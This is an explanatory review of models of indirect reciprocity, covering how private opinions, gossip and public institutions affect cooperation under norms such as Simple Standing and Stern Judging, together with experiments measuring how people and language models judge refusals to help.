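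For example, let b = 1 and c = 1/2, and suppose the careless player judges others by tossing a coin. If the residents' error rate is 0.05, they help each other 81% of the time and the coin-tosser 58% of the time. The coin-tosser helps half of the time, so compared with a resident it saves 0.16 per pair of turns by helping less but loses 0.23 in help received. If the residents' error rate is 0.20, they help each other 67% of the time and the coin-tosser 60% of the time. The coin-tosser then saves 0.083 and loses 0.067, so it does better than a resident.

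In the earlier study, error rates ranged from 0 to 1/2 and averaged 0.25 when uniformly distributed. This is well above the threshold of 0.146 for the payoffs used there, so the lack of a heavy penalty is expected. Le and Baek argue that above the threshold, increasingly careless players can invade until reputations become meaningless. Below it, the norm rewards careful players.

Simulations in which everyone saw every act confirmed the threshold, even though the formulas multiply average opinions and so treat them as independent. Le and Baek warn that this shortcut fails for L7. It predicts that half of all opinions are good, whereas in simulations with rare errors nearly all are. The threshold for Simple Standing also assumes that careful judgment takes no time or effort. If it did, careless observers would also save that time or effort, and carelessness would become advantageous at a lower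 error rate.

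## How shared observation and gossip restore cooperation

Disagreement lowers the share of good players and changes which strategies are advantageous. Murase and Hilbe trace both effects to g and to s = g2/g, the chance that a second observer shares a first observer's good opinion of a player. The value of s is 1 if observers always agree and g if their opinions are independent.

### The stationary share at any level of agreement

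With g2 = gs, the private rate equation for discriminators gives the stationary condition

g = εgs + (e2 + B_C)g(1 − s) + B_D(1 − 2g + gs)

where B_C and B_D are again the chances of a good label after helping and after refusing someone the observer regards as bad. Without execution errors, which the formulas below leave out, the solutions are

- Simple Standing: g* = (1 − e2) / [2(1 − e2) − qs]
- Stern Judging: g* = (1 − e2) / [1 + 2q(1 − s)]

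Under both norms, the share of good opinions equals the public value of 1 − e2 when s = 1 and the value for independent opinions when s = g. Between these two cases, the share rises with agreement. If s is 0.95 and e2 is 0.05, 91% of opinions are good under Simple Standing and 87% under Stern Judging.

The condition links g and s but does not fix either of them, because s depends on how people learn about each other. Once a model or simulation supplies s, the two numbers are enough to determine whether discriminators are stable, without the endless series of equations for three or more observers.

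### Why independent opinions cannot sustain discrimination

Suppose Ann decides whether to help Bob while Carol watches. Ann's reputation with Carol depends on what Carol thinks of Bob. If opinions are independent, Ann can't infer Carol's opinion of Bob from her own, so she gains nothing by treating people she likes differently from people she dislikes.

Murase and Hilbe turn this into a proof. Let Δ_G be the amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the chance of a good label when the observer regards the recipient as good, and Δ_B the same amount when the observer regards the recipient as bad. Now add one mutant who helps a fraction x of recipients, chosen in any way at all. The observer regards a fraction g of these recipients as good, whether or not the mutant helped them. Discriminators therefore regard the mutant as good with probability

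H = H_0 + Λx, where Λ = gΔ_G + (1 − g)Δ_B

and H_0 is the probability for someone who never helps. The mutant's payoff is

bH − cx = bH_0 + (bΛ − c)x

This payoff is linear in x, so its maximum is at one of the ends. Always helping is a best reply if bΛ exceeds c, and never helping is a best reply if bΛ is less than c. Discriminators help a fraction g of recipients, which puts them between the ends, so one of the two unconditional strategies earns more than they do.

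With b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05, Λ is 0.732 under Simple Standing. A defector earns 0.65, a discriminator 1.63 and an unconditional cooperator 1.85. If b/c were below 1.37, a player's payoff would fall the more often they helped, and the defector would do best. Under Stern Judging, half of all observers condemn any given act, so Λ is zero and defecting is the best reply however valuable help is.

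The only exception is bΛ = c, where the line is flat. The norm is then an equalizer like Generous Scoring, which is not evolutionarily stable either.

Murase and Hilbe tested the straight-line relationship between how often a mutant helps and how often residents help it by simulating 99 residents and one mutant, with an error rate of e2 = 0.02. The residents used Simple Standing, Stern Judging, Scoring or Shunning. Some mutants helped at random with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, and others followed their own second-order norms. In every case, the residents' rate of helping the mutant depended only on the mutant's own rate of helping, as predicted. Under Simple Standing with this error rate, the formula gives a 14% chance that a resident helps a mutant who never helps, and a 98% chance for one who always does.

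Adding more reputation levels does not solve the problem. The proof holds for any number of levels, and simulations of two three-level norms that are stable under public assessment again produced straight lines. The argument also holds when mutants are common. An observer with independent opinions cannot distinguish a discriminator from someone who helps at random at the same overall rate, so these random helpers earn the same as discriminators at any frequency.

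### Mixtures outside the proof

The proof covers only populations with at most two strategies, so it does not rule out a stable mixture that other strategies cannot invade. Earlier studies found that discriminators under Simple Standing can coexist with unconditional cooperators and keep out defectors.

For b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05, the private equations for several strategies give this mixture as about 59% cooperators and 41% discriminators. Donors help 97% of the time and everyone earns 1.94, slightly more than the 1.90 that discriminators earn with public labels. But a defector would earn almost as much, 1.93. The difference would hardly matter in a real population, where chance also affects who imitates whom, and it shrinks as errors become rarer.

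Murase and Hilbe leave open whether such mixtures can resist a wider range of mutants, including random helpers. In this example, a rare random helper would earn between 1.93 and 1.94, so selection would act against it only very weakly.

### How much agreement is enough

When opinions are correlated, Ann's view of Bob is a clue to Carol's. If Ann regards Bob as good, Carol does too with probability s. If Ann regards him as bad, Carol regards him as good with the lower probability

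u = g(1 − s) / (1 − g)

Discriminating is then the best action rule if

- b[sΔ_G + (1 − s)Δ_B] > c, so that helping people one regards as good pays
- b[uΔ_G + (1 − u)Δ_B] < c, so that helping people one regards as bad does not

With independent opinions, s and u both equal g, so the two left-hand sides are the same and the conditions contradict each other. With public labels, s = 1 and u = 0, and the conditions reduce to the stability conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for public assessment.

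For Simple Standing, the conditions become

1/(qs) < b/c < 1/(qu)

Below this range defectors can invade, and above it unconditional cooperators can. For Stern Judging, the second condition always holds, and the first is

b/c > 1 / [q(2s − 1)]

So Stern Judging needs s to be well above one half, but is never open to unconditional cooperators.

These conditions cover mutants who act differently but judge as the residents do. Murase and Hilbe point out that a mutant with a different assessment rule might agree with others more often, and so might still invade.

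### When everyone sees every act

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki proved that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment. Their proof is consistent with the result above, which applies only to independent opinions. They used the model in which everyone sees every act, and this produces a great deal of agreement under Simple Standing. At e2 = 0.05, s is 0.941 although g is only 0.902.

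Under Stern Judging, opinions are effectively independent even when everyone watches the same acts, and defectors can always invade. The proof therefore depends on whether opinions are independent, not on how many people are watching.

For Simple Standing, the formulas give a stable range of 1.18 < b/c < 2.04 at e2 = 0.05. When errors are rare, the range is 1 < b/c < 2. The upper limit is 2 because Ann might regard Bob as bad for two equally common reasons. She may have made a mistake, in which case nearly everyone else regards him as good, or he may have refused to help someone most people regard as good, in which case nearly everyone else regards him as bad too. Ann therefore loses her good label about half the time when she refuses to help Bob. A good label is worth b, so refusing is worthwhile only if b/2 is less than c.

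In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested each of the 16 second-order norms against the other 15. All players were discriminators, so they differed only in how they judged. Just three norms could be stable: Simple Standing, Shunning, and a norm that condemns everyone. Of these, only Simple Standing produces much cooperation.

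Shunning is stable over only a narrow range of b/c because its followers agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. At e2 = 0.05, g is 0.053 and s is 0.055. Against unconditional cooperators and defectors, the norm would be stable only for b/c between about 20.1 and 21.2.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also found that Simple Standing's stable range widens as errors become rarer, which seems to conflict with an upper limit of 2. The results differ because their most lenient mutants, who mean to regard everyone as good, also make assessment errors and so refuse to help a fraction e2 of the time, which damages their reputations. At e2 = 0.05, Simple Standing keeps out these mutants up to b/c = 6.4, but keeps out true unconditional cooperators only up to 2.04. The lower limit applies if people can decide to help everyone without judging anyone.

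*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* uses unconditional cooperators and defectors as the mutants and divides the leading eight norms into three types.

| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | good or bad | nearly full | 1 < b/c < 2 |
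| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | wider range of b/c |
| L6, L8 | bad | bad | at most 50% | L6 never, L8 only if b/c is very high |

Approving of a good donor who helps someone bad keeps cooperation high, but it also gives good labels to people who help everyone. Under L2 and L5, such a donor is judged bad, which lowers cooperation but keeps unconditional cooperators out.

Simple Standing almost disappeared in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, which used b/c = 5. That value is well outside the range in which Simple Standing can keep out unconditional cooperators, and once these are common, defectors can invade too. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki offer a different explanation, that the simulations measured how often chance lets a mutant take over a small population, which is not the same as evolutionary stability. Both factors probably contributed to the result.

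A compromise between Simple Standing and Stern Judging widens the range of b/c in which discriminators are stable. Murase and Hilbe let observers approve of help to a bad recipient with probability w, which is 1 under Simple Standing and 0 under Stern Judging. If errors are rare compared with w, about 2e2/w of opinions are bad and the upper limit on b/c is 2/w. At w = 1/2, discriminators resist unconditional cooperators up to b/c = 4, but twice as many opinions are bad as under Simple Standing. In simulations of 100 players with e2 = 0.02, about 90% of opinions were good at this w. The stable range shrank when fewer people saw each act, and it vanished as the number of witnesses approached one.

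### Gossip that copies opinions

People can also reach agreement by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, start from independent opinions, with one observer per act on average. Between rounds of observation, players gossip: a random player adopts another random player's opinion of some third person. Copying leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged but gradually removes disagreement, in the same way that chance removes genetic variation from a small population. After gossip of duration τ,

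1 − s = (1 − g)e^(−τ)

Without gossip, s = g, and with endless gossip, s = 1. Combining these limits with the stationary condition gives the values in the next table for e2 = 0.05.

| Gossip duration τ | g* under Stern Judging | Stern Judging is stable if | g* under Simple Standing | Simple Standing is stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | never | 0.813 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | b/c > 1.62 | 0.902 | 1.18 < b/c < 2.03 |
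| 1 | 0.880 | b/c > 1.22 | 0.928 | 1.14 < b/c < 3.26 |
| 2 | 0.935 | b/c > 1.13 | 0.944 | 1.12 < b/c < 8.70 |
| unlimited | 0.95 | b/c > 1.11 | 0.95 | b/c > 1.11 |

Gossip changes the average share of players judged good only indirectly. Copying opinions does not itself make more of them good, but once people agree, they less often judge a donor bad for an act the donor considered right.

For Stern Judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the shortest duration at which discriminators can resist defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05, it is 0.22, and at that duration 61% of opinions are good. They considered only unconditional cooperators and defectors as rivals, but Murase and Hilbe obtained the same duration when mutants can use any action rule.

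Simple Standing needs more gossip at these payoffs (τ above 0.92), because unconditional cooperators can invade when there is less. But too little gossip does more harm under Stern Judging, where the invaders are defectors.

Even small values of τ represent a lot of gossip. In the version that Murase and Hilbe simulate, a duration of τ means that each opinion is replaced τN/2 times between observations, where N is the number of players. Stern Judging's minimum of 0.22 therefore amounts to about 11 replacements per opinion with 100 players and about 110 with 1,000. This fits Murase and Hilbe's suggestion that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits the size of cooperative groups, at least if people can gossip only in random pairs.

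### Separate circles of gossip

Gossip may also stay within groups. Kessinger and colleagues divide the population into K equal groups whose members share all their opinions with each other but not with outsiders. If the groups judge independently, the chance that two random people belong to different groups, 1 − 1/K, replaces e^(−τ). Players in a population split into two groups therefore agree as much as those in a single population with τ = 0.69.

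With e2 = 0.05, the share of good players under Stern Judging is 0.95 for one group, 0.81 for two, 0.70 for three and 0.64 for four. When b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators can resist defectors if there are up to four groups, but not if there are five. Stern Judging can work with more groups if people interact more within their own group, because donors and their recipients' other acquaintances then share opinions more often.

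Kessinger and colleagues found that Simple Standing resists defectors for any number of groups when b = 2, c = 1 and the error rates are 0.02. However, with two groups and e2 = 0.05, unconditional cooperators can invade Simple Standing once b/c exceeds 2.43.

### Institutions that issue a verdict

One person who announces a verdict to everybody creates agreement far more easily than gossip in pairs. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, study the benefit of such an announcement under Stern Judging. An institution with a single member is equivalent to ordinary public assessment, under which only 9.5% of rare defectors have a good label at e2 = 0.05. Without the institution, everyone ends up defecting and earns nothing.

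People should therefore be willing to pay a tax of up to their entire gain from cooperation, (b − c)(1 − e2), which is 1.90 for b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05. If the tax takes a fraction r of this gain, some discriminators may be tempted not to pay. The institution can deter them by auditing each person with a probability above r and labelling evaders bad. No one has to give up any extra payoff to punish evaders, because discriminators do so by refusing to help them.

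This valuation depends on the norm. Under Simple Standing, the mixture of cooperators and discriminators described above earns 1.94 without any institution, so nobody would have a reason to pay for public verdicts if that mixture lasted.

Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, vary the number of an institution's members and how many must approve of a person. A strict institution labels a person good only if all its members approve, and a tolerant one does so if at least one approves. The next table shows the effect of this threshold when two members each judge a different act by the same donor, using the recipient's published label, with e2 = 0.05.

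| Institution | g* under Simple Standing and Stern Judging | b/c needed to keep out defectors under these two norms | g* under Scoring and Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| one member | 0.950 | 1.11 | 0.500 |
| two members, strict | 0.903 | 1.02 | 0.003 |
| two members, tolerant | 0.998 | 1.11 | 0.997 |

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, discriminators lose some of their good labels when the rule is strict, but defectors lose nearly all of theirs, because both of a defector's acts must now be judged good. Under Scoring and Shunning, a tolerant rule stops bad labels from spreading, because a discriminator who has refused one bad recipient keeps a good label as long as the other act was approved.

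In simulations of 50 players with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02, Radzvilavicius and colleagues also found that strict institutions produced the most cooperation under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and tolerant ones under Scoring and Shunning. Two members per institution were usually enough. Players who could choose between their own judgement and the institution's tended to adopt the institution's because it raised their payoffs.

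However, the players in these simulations could only help everyone, help nobody or discriminate. This restriction matters for tolerant institutions, under which a player can occasionally refuse to help and keep a good reputation. In the example with two members and Scoring, discriminators earn 1.99 at b = 3 and c = 1, while someone who helped a random 85% of recipients would earn 2.05.

### Why averaging is different from a verdict

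A community could also form a public reputation by averaging everyone's private opinions. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models this with opinions and help that can take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging removes disagreement quickly, but full cooperation recovers from small errors only under L1, L3 and L4. Under L7, errors neither grow nor fade, and the other four norms lose full cooperation.

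Stern Judging fails here even if everyone agrees. Suppose all players have a reputation of 0.9 and therefore give each other 90% of the full amount of help. In the model's version of the norm, observers partly condemn a donor both for holding back from a mostly good recipient and for helping someone who is not entirely good. The donor's reputation falls to 0.82, then 0.70, then 0.58, and eventually settles at one half. If x is the distance from a perfect reputation, each full update increases x by x(1 − 2x), the same expression that describes the spread of bad opinions when people judge independently.

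With a yes-or-no verdict, by contrast, everyone knows whether a recipient deserves help, so donors can do exactly what the norm requires. Gossip that copies whole opinions has the same advantage. Averaging has a second drawback in Mun and colleagues' model, where norms that judge slightly differently can drift into the population, presumably because their followers end up with the same averaged opinions as everyone else.

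## What measured judgements imply for the stationary share

The formulas for g* take the assessment rule as given. Among discriminators who make no execution errors, only the verdicts on helping a good player and on refusing to help a bad one affect the share of good players. Nearly everyone approves of the help, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people approve of the refusal, which Simple Standing and Stern Judging judge good and Scoring and Shunning judge bad.

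### Judgements inferred from helping

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people judge by Scoring or by standing. In each of 23 groups of seven, one member had secret instructions never to help. The others refused to help this person when they were donors. Only Scoring condemns such refusals, so the researchers looked at how the group later treated those donors.

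Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reports that over 16 rounds, donors who refused to help the uncooperative player were themselves refused almost as often as scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. In 12 of the groups, players also received information about the recipient's own past recipients, but it had no obvious effect, probably because everyone had watched all the earlier interactions. The donors seem to have expected to be refused help, since they compensated by helping others more.

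Milinski suggests standing requires too much information. To judge whether Bob's refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether Bob's recipient had refused someone without good reason, which depends on the recipient before that, and so on. A single gap in this history can make the judgement impossible, while a running total of helpful acts is still useful with a few gaps. The two-label models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone knows the recipient's current label.

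In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) made the context of a refusal much easier to find. In their experiment, 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions and, in 12 of the 16 groups, could click on one to see what the recipient had known at the time. Clicking was free in six of these groups and cost five points in the other six.

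Donors mostly asked about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it was not. In the regression, the odds that a donor helped were about 16 times higher if the donor learned that the recipient had refused someone who never helped than if the recipient had refused someone who always helped.

However, donors looked up a refusal in only about one in five of the decisions where they could. The most common type of player considered only how often the recipient had helped, and helped 4% of recipients with three refusals and 81% of those with none. A substantial minority responded to the context, and all but one of them rewarded justified refusals.

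Both experiments infer judgements from helping, but a donor may refuse someone to save money without thinking badly of them, or help someone to protect their own reputation. Swakman and colleagues identified a few players who helped to protect their reputation. These players helped less often after they had recently helped others.

### Judgements measured directly

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people for their opinions instead. They ran three experiments with 200 Japanese participants each. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and in the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. The third describes a giving game between anonymous players. The person asking is either well liked or unpopular in the first two experiments, and in the game has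 donated in all or none of five earlier rounds.

Participants rated how reliable and likeable the donor was and how much sympathy they felt for the donor. The combined score ran from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The regression results imply the following medians.

| Scenario | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
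| Night shift | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Personal advice | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Giving game | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The median rating for refusing to help a bad recipient was exactly at the midpoint in all three experiments. Most individual participants seem to have been neutral, because the ratings had a single peak in the middle. If half had approved and half had disapproved, there would have been two peaks. Participants also clearly approved of helping a bad recipient, which counts against Stern Judging and Shunning.

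Yamamoto and colleagues interpret the neutral ratings as a sign that people withhold judgement and leave the donor's reputation as it was. They note that this matches the assessment rule of L1, under which a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps their earlier reputation. But the donors in their scenarios had no earlier reputation to keep, and the neutral ratings may instead mean that participants did not know what to think.

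A later experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) used 18 scenarios in which the donor could also have a good reputation, a bad one or none. This design can show whether a neutral verdict preserves the donor's old label or replaces it. Participants gave neutral ratings to recipients they knew nothing about, whereas full cooperation in the models with unknown labels requires people to treat such recipients as good.

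People may also judge refusals differently depending on who is involved. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then had them judge donors from either group who helped or refused recipients from either group. If verdicts depend on group membership, the share of good players must be calculated separately for each group.

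### From the verdict to the share of good players

Let r be the probability that the norm's verdict on a justified refusal is "good", before any assessment error. Then P_B = e2 + qr, and without execution errors the general formula becomes

g* = (e2 + qr) / (2e2 + qr)

The next table gives the results for e2 = 0.05 and, for comparison, the share when donors also make execution errors at the same rate.

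| r | g* at e1 = 0 | g* at e1 = 0.05 | Bad labels that follow from one mistake, including the first (e1 = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 10 |

Without execution errors, reducing r from 1 to 0.5 lowers the share by only four percentage points, while reducing r from 0.1 to 0 lowers the share by 24 points. When observers excuse half of all justified refusals, most chains of bad labels end almost at once. The average mistake then leads to 1.8 bad labels, compared with one at r = 1 (last column), and mistakes are rare.

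Chains become long only when observers almost never excuse a refusal. The share of bad players is e2/(2e2 + qr), so r has little effect once qr is much larger than 2e2. The terms 2e2 and qr are equal at r = 0.11, where a quarter of players are bad, compared with half at r = 0. If observers are more accurate, the steep part of the curve is closer to r = 0. At e2 = 0.01, the share of good players is 0.92 even when r is 0.1.

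Yamamoto and colleagues' neutral ratings therefore imply a high share of good players on either interpretation. The share is 0.91 if neutral observers who had to choose a label would toss a coin (r = 0.5), and 0.95 if they leave the old label in place, as under L1.

The experiment by Swakman and colleagues gives a rougher estimate of the share. Suppose that one observer in five excuses justified refusals, the rest condemn them, and the whole population adopts the verdict of one random observer. Then r is 0.2 and the share is 0.82. If observers did not share their opinions, this mixture would also create disagreement, which the formula leaves out.

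The 2001 experiment is the hardest to translate into a value of g*. Its result was close to Scoring, so r should be close to zero. But r = 0.1 would also be close to Scoring, and it would raise the share from 0.50 to 0.74. To be of much use here, an estimate of r would have to be precise to within a few percentage points, and data from 23 groups are unlikely to provide that.

### Why a high share gives donors no reason to refuse

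One might conclude that discrimination works well at r = 0.5, since 91% of players are good. But whether donors should refuse depends on how much more often observers would approve of help. If they always approve of helping a bad recipient, as the participants in the 2020 experiments mostly did, the stability condition says that refusing pays only if

r > 1 − c/(qb)

For b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05, refusing to help bad recipients is the better choice only if r exceeds 0.63. At r = 0.5, a discriminator earns 1.82 per pair of turns and a lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.85. Everyone would then have a slight reason to help bad recipients too, which defectors could later exploit. With the lower payoff ratio of 1.25 in Swakman and colleagues' experiment, a good label brings less benefit, and refusing is better once r exceeds 0.11.

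The two interpretations of the neutral ratings lead to similar shares but have different consequences for stability. If a neutral rating means that a coin toss decides the donor's new label, discriminators are stable only for b/c below 2.2. If it means that the donor keeps the old label, good donors lose nothing by refusing bad recipients and have no reason to help them, however large b is.

Milinski reports that people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, and that even justified punishment leaves their reputation unchanged. If observers are also neutral about refusals to help, the punishing rule in the 2009 model is not stable, because donors do better by refusing and avoiding the cost of punishing.

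### Quantities that the experiments did not measure

None of these experiments measured the stationary share. Swakman and colleagues' groups played long enough for reputations to settle, with about 50 donations per player, but nobody asked the players whom they regarded as good. The players' overall helping rate of 55% can't be used as the stationary share, because they followed several strategies and judged refusals differently.

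The experiments also did not measure execution and assessment errors separately. A participant who gives a low rating to a helpful donor may have misread the scenario or may sincerely disapprove. If observers approve of 14% of justified refusals, r could be 0.1 and e2 0.05, or r could be zero and e2 0.14. The share of good players would be 0.74 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring P_G and P_B directly, as the fractions of discriminators who get a good label after meeting good and bad recipients. These two numbers determine g* whatever the error rates are. Researchers would still need the separate error rates to predict how g* would change if, for example, observers became more careful.

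Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as largely consistent with the principles behind the leading eight, but call the evidence on justified punishment mixed. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Players had to keep track of everyone's history in the 2001 study, could look up one past decision in the 2016 study, and read a plain description of the recipient in the 2020 study.

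### Judgements by language models

Researchers have also measured r for language models, which people increasingly consult about social situations. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios each. Each scenario stated whether the model had previously thought well or badly of the recipient and whether the donor helped. The model then had to judge the donor "good" or "bad". The names, wording and kind of help varied.

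The table shows five of the models, all of which always approved of helping a good recipient. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula for g* and the stability condition, with e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.05.

| Model | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient (r) | g* | Discriminators are stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
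| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | 0.61 | 1.11 < b/c < 1.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 1.12 < b/c < 1.35 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | 0.93 | 1.38 < b/c < 3.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | 0.94 | b/c > 1.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | 0.94 | never |

Llama 3.3 and Llama 2 lead to the same share of good players, but Llama 3.3's verdicts are close to those of Stern Judging, while Llama 2's are nearly all favourable. Pires and colleagues put the verdicts into reputation equations for 100 players who could discriminate, always help or never help, and who imitated more successful strategies. With b/c = 5, error rates of 0.01 and public labels, the predicted cooperation rate was about 0.96 for norms near Stern Judging, 0.75 near Simple Standing, 0.51 near Scoring and 0.24 near Shunning.

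Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 came close to maximum cooperation, and Llama 2 7B produced none. When the simulated players kept their opinions private, cooperation under Llama 3.3 fell almost to zero, while models close to Scoring still supported a moderate amount.

These values of r are averages over very different scenarios. The models excused a refusal much less often when the scenario named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, also declined to answer, most often when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these answers out, although Yamamoto and colleagues believe that people do withhold judgement. Newer models have since replaced all 21, so the numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of current systems.

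Telling the models that the goal was to maximize cooperation moved their verdicts towards Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, approved of 44% of justified refusals, down from 70%. With public labels, this shift would lower cooperation.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* put similar questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 times per case, about a three-player game in which each player can contribute to a common pool. The norms that best sustain cooperation in this game require a good player to contribute when both others are good, and allow the player to hold back when exactly one is bad.

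When given only a description of the game, both models largely followed Scoring. After the researchers explained the principles behind the leading eight, or said that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riders, the models approved more often of holding back when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, they still approved in only a minority of cases. The researchers do not predict a cooperation rate from these verdicts, but argue that free riders could invade a population that relied on them.
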